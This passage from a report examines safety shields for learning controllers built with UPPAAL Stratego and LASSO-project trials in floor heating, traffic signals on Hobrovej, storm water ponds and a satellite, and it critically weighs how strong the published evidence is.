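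The shields also made learning easier. Because they prevent cars from being hit from behind, each car depends only on the traffic ahead, and the program can train the cars one after another. For ten cars, this reduced the average cost to 26,435, compared with 71,871 when permitted actions were chosen at random. A single controller trained to steer all the cars could in theory have coordinated them better, but it had too many combinations to learn and hardly improved on random choice.

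In *UPPAAL COSHY* (2025), Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues built the sampling method into UPPAAL, with support from the same funders as the coordinate work. The user states the safety requirement, the relevant variables and the number of cells, and the tool computes a shield that Stratego can use for learning. A companion program merges neighbouring cells that permit the same actions into larger boxes. The merging removes no permitted actions, unlike the simplification in the SOS study. It reduced 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 boxes for the bouncing ball, and 136,800 cells to 571 boxes for the voltage converter.

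Automation weakened the safety evidence in two ways. The 2023 method covered chance outcomes systematically, but the researchers had to set this up by hand for each model. UPPAAL Coshy samples the outcomes at random, which Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge "may generally miss some corner-case behavior". Users can have it take repeated samples, and the team took 20 per starting point for the models with the most randomness. The final check was also smaller, with 10,000 runs per model instead of a million. None failed, but this only shows with 99% confidence that at least 99.947% of runs are safe, so up to about one in 1,900 could still fail. Users can order more test runs, and would need them before putting such a shield into a product.

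### Zero risk or limited risk

All these shields aim to exclude every possible violation, which is impossible in some systems. If a gust of wind always has a tiny chance of pushing a drone into a wall, an exact game deletes every state, leaving no safe strategy for learning to improve. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) instead limit the probability of ever reaching a bad state to, say, 0.05.

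The existing tool for this, the delta-shield, blocks any action that is much riskier than the safest one available. The small risks it allows can still add up to more than the limit. In a power management model, a greedy controller with one such shield had a failure probability of 0.479, although the limit was 0.01.

Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no shield can both enforce a limit on the probability of a crash and leave every safe controller alone. Suppose a drone drifts left or right with equal probability, each side has a safe route and a fatal short cut, and the limit is 0.5. A controller that takes the short cut on only one side stays within the limit, but one that takes it on both sides always crashes. The shield can observe only the side where the drone ended up. If it permits both short cuts, it is unsafe, and if it blocks either, it interferes with a safe controller.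 The conflict disappears when the limit is zero, because no safe controller then ever takes a short cut.

Their alternative starts with the safest actions and adds others from recorded runs, as long as the worst permitted behaviour stays within the limit. In a drone delivery task, a greedy controller without a shield crashed with probability 0.912. A zero-risk shield prevented all crashes but accepted only 16% of the controller's choices. With a limit of 0.2, the new shield accepted 74%, and the crash probability rose to the limit, at 0.200.

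These results show that strictness can severely restrict a controller. However, every model tested had some way to avoid all risk, so the results do not cover the case that motivates the argument. Heck and colleagues also report how many choices were accepted but not how many parcels arrived, so the practical benefit is unclear.

Another drawback of a risk limit is that, unlike the zero-risk guarantee, it depends on accurate probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with unknown probabilities by learning a model that allows for estimation errors, and its shield keeps to the limit with a stated confidence. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both standards. It applies limits of 0.01 and 0.001 where a simulated agent may slip into lava, and a limit of zero against an opponent that hunts the agent. The difference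 makes sense because one can estimate the probability of a slip, whereas an opponent may always choose the worst move for the agent.

The sampled shields from Aalborg already accept some risk. UPPAAL Coshy can handle disturbances with no upper bound, such as normally distributed ones. Such a disturbance could push the system into any cell, so an exact computation would rule out every action. The tool can still return a shield because its samples miss the extremes. Nobody chooses the size of this risk in advance, and later test runs only put an upper limit on it.

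## Trials in heating, traffic, storm water and satellites

LASSO's researchers also worked on a particular house, road and storm water pond, mostly with outside partners. The traffic light work progressed furthest, from simulation to public roads. The floor heating work reached a demonstrator with real hardware, and the storm water work stayed in simulation. For cruise control, the researchers had first computed a shield and then learned a controller inside it. They did not do this in any of these three projects, so the trials test the learning half of the method much more than the proof half.

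### Floor heating and online synthesis

The project's partner for floor heating was Seluxit, a Danish home-automation company, and they studied a family house with eleven rooms. Each room has its own loop of hot-water pipe under the floor, a valve that opens or closes the loop, and a wireless sensor that reports the temperature every 15 minutes. The existing "bang-bang" controller opens the valve of every room below its target temperature and closes the rest. It does not account for the weather, the heat that passes between rooms or the limited capacity of the system. When too many valves are open, water circulates only in the shortest loops, so none reaches the living room, which has the longest loop.

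Eleven valves allow 2,048 settings every 15 minutes, which makes over four million combinations in half an hour. When the researchers asked Stratego for a strategy covering a longer time, it found sensible settings for the first two periods and then simply left the heating off. The 2016 floor-heating study therefore introduced online synthesis, which recomputes the strategy during operation, from the latest measurements and over a short future horizon. The cycle takes 15 minutes:

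1. The controller reads the temperatures and sets the valves according to the strategy it learned during the previous cycle.
2. Stratego takes the new readings and the weather forecast as its starting point, simulates the next 45 minutes many times and learns which settings keep the rooms closest to their targets.
3. At the next reading the controller uses the first decision of this strategy, discards the rest and starts again.

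Even over 45 minutes, the valves can be set in more than eight billion combinations, so the researchers split the house into rooms 1 to 5 and rooms 6 to 11. Stratego first learns settings for the first five valves, assuming the bang-bang rule controls the other six. It then fixes that strategy and learns settings for the other six. Each step involves 32 or 64 possible settings per period instead of 2,048. The two groups of rooms share the heating capacity in proportion to how far each is from its targets. Splitting the house makes the problem manageable but doesn't guarantee the best overall strategy.

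The team tested the controller in three-day simulations, mostly with weather data from Aalborg airport. Besides bang-bang, they compared it with a brute-force controller that tries all 2,048 settings but looks only one period ahead. For the whole house, the two gave similar comfort, and Stratego was about ten times faster. Stratego did slightly better when a warm afternoon was coming, because it closed the valves earlier, and slightly worse when a cold house had to warm up quickly. Brute force involves no learning, so much of the gain over the existing controller probably came from using a model of the house rather than from learning.

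*Optimal Controller Synthesis with Application to Floor Heating* (Lux and Srba, 2018) gives figures for simulated weather from five cities. In Aalborg's weather, Stratego reduced the penalty for missed temperatures by 43% and energy use by about 10% compared with bang-bang control. The reductions were 52% and 6% in Murmansk, and 37% and 2% in Anadyr. If the penalty squares each deviation, as the brute-force comparison suggests, a 43% reduction means the typical deviation shrank by about a quarter.

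These simulations were an easier test for the controller than a real house would be. In the 2016 study, the simulated house followed the same heat equations as the controller's model, so the test left out most modelling errors. The main exception was the doors, which followed a schedule that the controller did not have. Comfort was the only objective. The model included the capacity limit, but the team set no safety requirement for a shield to enforce.

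Lux and Srba also describe a demonstrator with the same hardware as the house, connected to a simulation that ran 60 times faster than real time. Eriksen, Huang and colleagues (2017) report in *Uppaal Stratego for Intelligent Traffic Lights* that the tool chain extended to the relays in the house, which let Stratego control the real heating. But neither source gives temperatures or energy bills from a period when Stratego controlled the heating while the family lived there. In *A toolchain for domestic heat-pump control using Uppaal Stratego*, Hasrat, Jensen and colleagues (2023) later turned to heat pumps, where a controller can cut costs by shifting consumption to other times.

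### Four junctions on Hobrovej

Traffic control needs faster decisions than heating. Eriksen, Huang and colleagues began with one simulated junction in Køge, south of Copenhagen. At peak load, cars waited 13 seconds on average with Stratego, compared with 37 seconds under a controller that used detector loops in the road. Most of the gain was on the side road, where the average wait in one direction fell from 169 seconds to 28. In light traffic, waits were slightly longer with Stratego, at 8 seconds compared with 6 under the loop-based controller.

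The larger study dealt with Hobrovej, a main road into Aalborg that carries 20,000 to 30,000 vehicles a day. In *Controlling Signalized Intersections using Machine Learning*, Eriksen, Lahrmann and colleagues (2020) simulated four of its junctions in VISSIM, a commercial program that models each vehicle separately. They based the simulated traffic on counts from the road between 7 and 9 in the morning. The baseline was the existing signal control. Three junctions ran on preset times, adjusted somewhat to traffic, as a green wave, in which successive lights turn green as a group of cars arrives. The fourth responded fully to traffic.

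Every second, the new controller received the estimated arrival time of each car within 200 metres of a junction. Stratego built a small model from these data and recent traffic flow, learned a strategy that minimised the total delay at that junction, and set the lights for the next second. The four controllers did not communicate, but each detected the cars that the previous junction had released, so together they could form a green wave without a common timetable.

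Eriksen and colleagues summarise the results as reductions of 30% to 50% in delays, queues and stops, and about 20% in fuel use and travel time. The detailed figures vary more:

| Measure | Reduction compared with existing control |
|---|---|
| Average delay, by junction | 27–54% |
| Queue length, by junction | 42–64% |
| Number of stops, by junction | 20–59% |
| Fuel use, by junction | 19–28% |
| Travel time along Hobrovej, northbound | 29% |
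| Travel time along Hobrovej, southbound | 16% |

At the largest junction, the average delay fell from 20 to 9 seconds per vehicle. All twelve traffic streams there improved, by 31% to 71%, so the main road did not benefit at the side roads' expense. Eriksen (2019), in *The green wave of the future*, estimated the economic benefit on Hobrovej at around 10 million kroner, about two thirds from saved time and the rest from saved fuel.

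However, the study left out pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians need enough green time to cross, which limits how freely a controller can switch the lights. The model can guarantee a minimum green time through its clocks, but the experiment did not show how much of the gain would remain with realistic crossing times. The controller also had perfect information because VISSIM supplied the position of every car, whereas real radar misses some. *Anvendelse af i trafikplanlægningen* (Tøfting, 2021), an article for a Danish traffic journal, gives typical detection rates of 80 to 90% at large junctions with several lanes and 90 to 95% at small ones.

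### From the simulator to the street

Eriksen, Larsen and two of their co-authors on the Hobrovej study, Harry Lahrmann and Jakob Haahr Taankvist, founded a company, Advanced Traffic Systems (ATS), to sell the technology. ATS supplies a small computer that reads the radar and sends instructions to the existing signal cabinet. By May 2019 ATS had installed a system in Aarhus, and a test in Vejle followed. Aalborg University's *AAU spin-out makes traffic run smoothly* (2020) reports an 18% reduction in delays at the Vejle junction, which is on a major road into the town.

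The engineering consultancy COWI evaluated the Vejle test and found smaller effects. Its results appear in *Data Dreven Trafikstyring*, a presentation by Tøfting, an investor and board member of ATS. Waiting time fell by 16% in the morning and 13% in the afternoon. Queuing fell by 19% in the morning but rose by 5% in the afternoon, when there were also 4.5% more vehicles. A separate analysis of GPS positions from 20,000 cars found the change in travel time for each hour of the day, which ranged from an increase of 0.6 seconds per car to a decrease of 5.6 seconds. In the morning peak, travel times fell in one direction and rose in the other because the algorithm had moved green time to match the chosen priorities.

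These gains are well below most of the simulated ones, although Vejle is a different junction with a different baseline. They are still the best evidence that the method works outside a simulator, because the trial involved real drivers, imperfect radar and an outside evaluator.

It is less clear how much of this credit belongs to Stratego. The university calls UPPAAL the core of the ATS technology, but in its presentation the company calls the optimiser "Monte Carlo Tree Search", a method that explores possible sequences of decisions by random simulation. The optimiser compares 1,000 to 3,000 signal plans for the next 20 to 25 seconds and chooses the one with the lowest weighted travel time. This is the same online principle as on Hobrovej, but ATS may have replaced Stratego with purpose-built software.

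The limits in the ATS system are traffic rules rather than the results of a timed game. An engineer can specify, for example, that once a car has waited 60 seconds, its direction gets a green light in the next phase for at most 30 seconds. In 2020 Eriksen told the university that the company still needed to prove the technology was reliable "in terms of traffic safety", though he did not expect this to be a problem.

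Tøfting's 2021 article, written for a supplier called IntelliGO, describes a test at the Aarhus junction in which each bus or lorry counted as much as ten cars. Travel times fell by 7 to 10 seconds in the favoured direction and rose in the others. In another comparison, measured over only a day and a half and analysed by the supplier itself, IntelliGO's control reduced delay by about 26%. The article does not explain how IntelliGO relates to ATS, but both used the same test junctions in Vejle and Aarhus. By August 2021, IntelliGO was being introduced at five to ten municipal junctions.

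ATS had expected many orders after Aarhus, but they never came. In Witten's *From AAU to Istanbul* (2025), Eriksen blames procurement rules and obstacles from the suppliers of signal cabinets, whom municipalities were unwilling or afraid to challenge. Intetra, a Turkish road-toll company, later invested in ATS. By November 2025, the system was in pilot projects at major junctions in five Turkish cities, including Istanbul, and in a trial in Baghdad. Intetra also markets IntelliFlow, a signal-control algorithm that uses reinforcement learning, according to ITS International's *Intetra showcases TrafficTower traffic management platform* (2024). It is unclear whether IntelliFlow contains ATS software.

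### Storm water ponds

The safety requirement in the storm water study was to keep a detention pond from overflowing. Such a pond collects rain from streets and roofs and releases it slowly into a stream. If it overflows, the sudden discharge can flood land downstream. But water that stays in the pond longer drops more of its polluting particles, so a controller should keep the level high without letting it reach the top.

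For *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (2021), Goorden, Larsen and colleagues worked with water engineers at Aalborg University to model a pond south of Aarhus. The existing outlet releases up to 95 litres per second. In simulation, they replaced it with a valve that Stratego could switch hourly between 25%, 100% and 150% of that maximum. The team learned a strategy in advance for a three-day forecast based on rain in September 2019, with 10% uncertainty in its timing and intensity. They left online synthesis for later work.

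When the water started 100 cm above its permanent level, the fixed outlet let the pond overflow in one of ten simulated runs. The learned strategy prevented the overflow by keeping the level lower, but its penalty for unsettled particles was 22% higher. When the water started at the permanent level, the strategy reduced that penalty by 18%. From a starting level of 150 cm, Stratego found no strategy that met the limit, and Goorden and colleagues suggest using such a result as a flood warning.

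The comparison favours the new valve, which releases about 143 litres per second at its highest setting. The pond's permit allows only 95, so part of the valve's protection against overflow may come from exceeding the permitted flow.

The word "guaranteeing" in the study's abstract is also too strong. Goorden and colleagues describe Stratego's usual procedure, which solves the timed game first, but according to a footnote they put the no-overflow condition into the learning query instead. The two conditions are equivalent for any single run, but learning uses only sampled runs, while solving a timed game covers every rain pattern the model allows. For the same reason, a failed search from 150 cm does not prove that no safe strategy exists.

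The published numbers are also inconsistent. The forecast adds up to roughly 5 mm of rain in three days. On the stated catchment of 0.59 hectares, that is about 32 cubic metres of water, which would raise a pond of 5,572 square metres by less than a centimetre. The water would have to rise two metres to overflow from a level of 100 cm. Either a printed value is wrong or the model contains a unit error, so the results illustrate the method but do not reliably predict how this pond would behave.

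The water utilities HOFOR, from Copenhagen, and Aarhus Vand joined the work in a later project, Aalborg University's *Verifiable and safe AI for Autonomous Systems*. The other listed partners are the pump manufacturer Grundfos, Seluxit and the IT University of Copenhagen. The project aimed to let companies generate near-optimal controllers that are correct by construction. Aalborg dates it 2021–2024, while the IT University of Copenhagen gives March 2021 to September 2025 and lists about 3.7 million kroner from Innovation Fund Denmark. The project descriptions do not mention any controller that a partner put into daily use.

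### A satellite and users elsewhere

GOMX-3 was a small satellite built by the Danish company GomSpace. Its operators had to decide when to run its instruments and radio links without draining the battery, which powered it when the Earth blocked the sun. CORDIS lists a 2016 paper on the satellite, written with researchers in Germany and the Netherlands, among LASSO's publications. The team planned the tasks with UPPAAL Cora, a branch of the tool that finds the sequence of actions minimizing a chosen quantity in a timed model, and checked the plans against a more detailed battery model. The operators used the resulting schedules to run the satellite in orbit.

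This case involved real operation, but it used Cora rather than Stratego. Cora does not treat the environment as an opponent or learn a strategy. The final project report lists mission planning for nano-satellites among Stratego's case studies, though this may refer to other work. Stratego had also been used for battery-aware scheduling in a study published shortly before LASSO began.

Groups outside Aalborg have also adapted Stratego to their own problems, though in research studies rather than products. Researchers in Hyderabad extended the traffic-light method to junctions that coordinate with each other, which the Hobrovej controllers did not do. A team in Hamburg applied online synthesis to a flexible medical needle that must reach a target without damaging the tissue around it. The needle's controller has to preserve safety while it updates its plan from new observations, a combination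 missing from the heating and traffic trials.

### How fast industry took it up

When the grant ended in April 2022, there was a heating demonstrator, two Danish test junctions and a supplier introducing related technology at a handful more. The Turkish pilots came later, and even in 2025 Eriksen described ATS as only "starting our deployment journey". In its final report on CORDIS, the project team wrote that industrial take-up went "much faster than anticipated", but the record better fits the team's next statement, that "progress on making industrial transfer to external partners is being made" in home automation and traffic control.

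The team's statement could still be true, because the report does not specify what the team had anticipated. A spin-out with equipment on public roads is also more than many basic-research projects produce. But the record shows only early trials by a few companies.

Both traffic studies acknowledge funding only from the DiCyPS centre. LASSO supported research on the same tool during those years and may have helped indirectly, but this application, the closest to the market, was not a direct result of the ERC grant. The floor-heating study lists LASSO alongside DiCyPS, two EU projects (Cassting and Sensation) and a Chinese-Danish research centre. LASSO and CLAIRE, a Villum foundation project, funded the storm water study.
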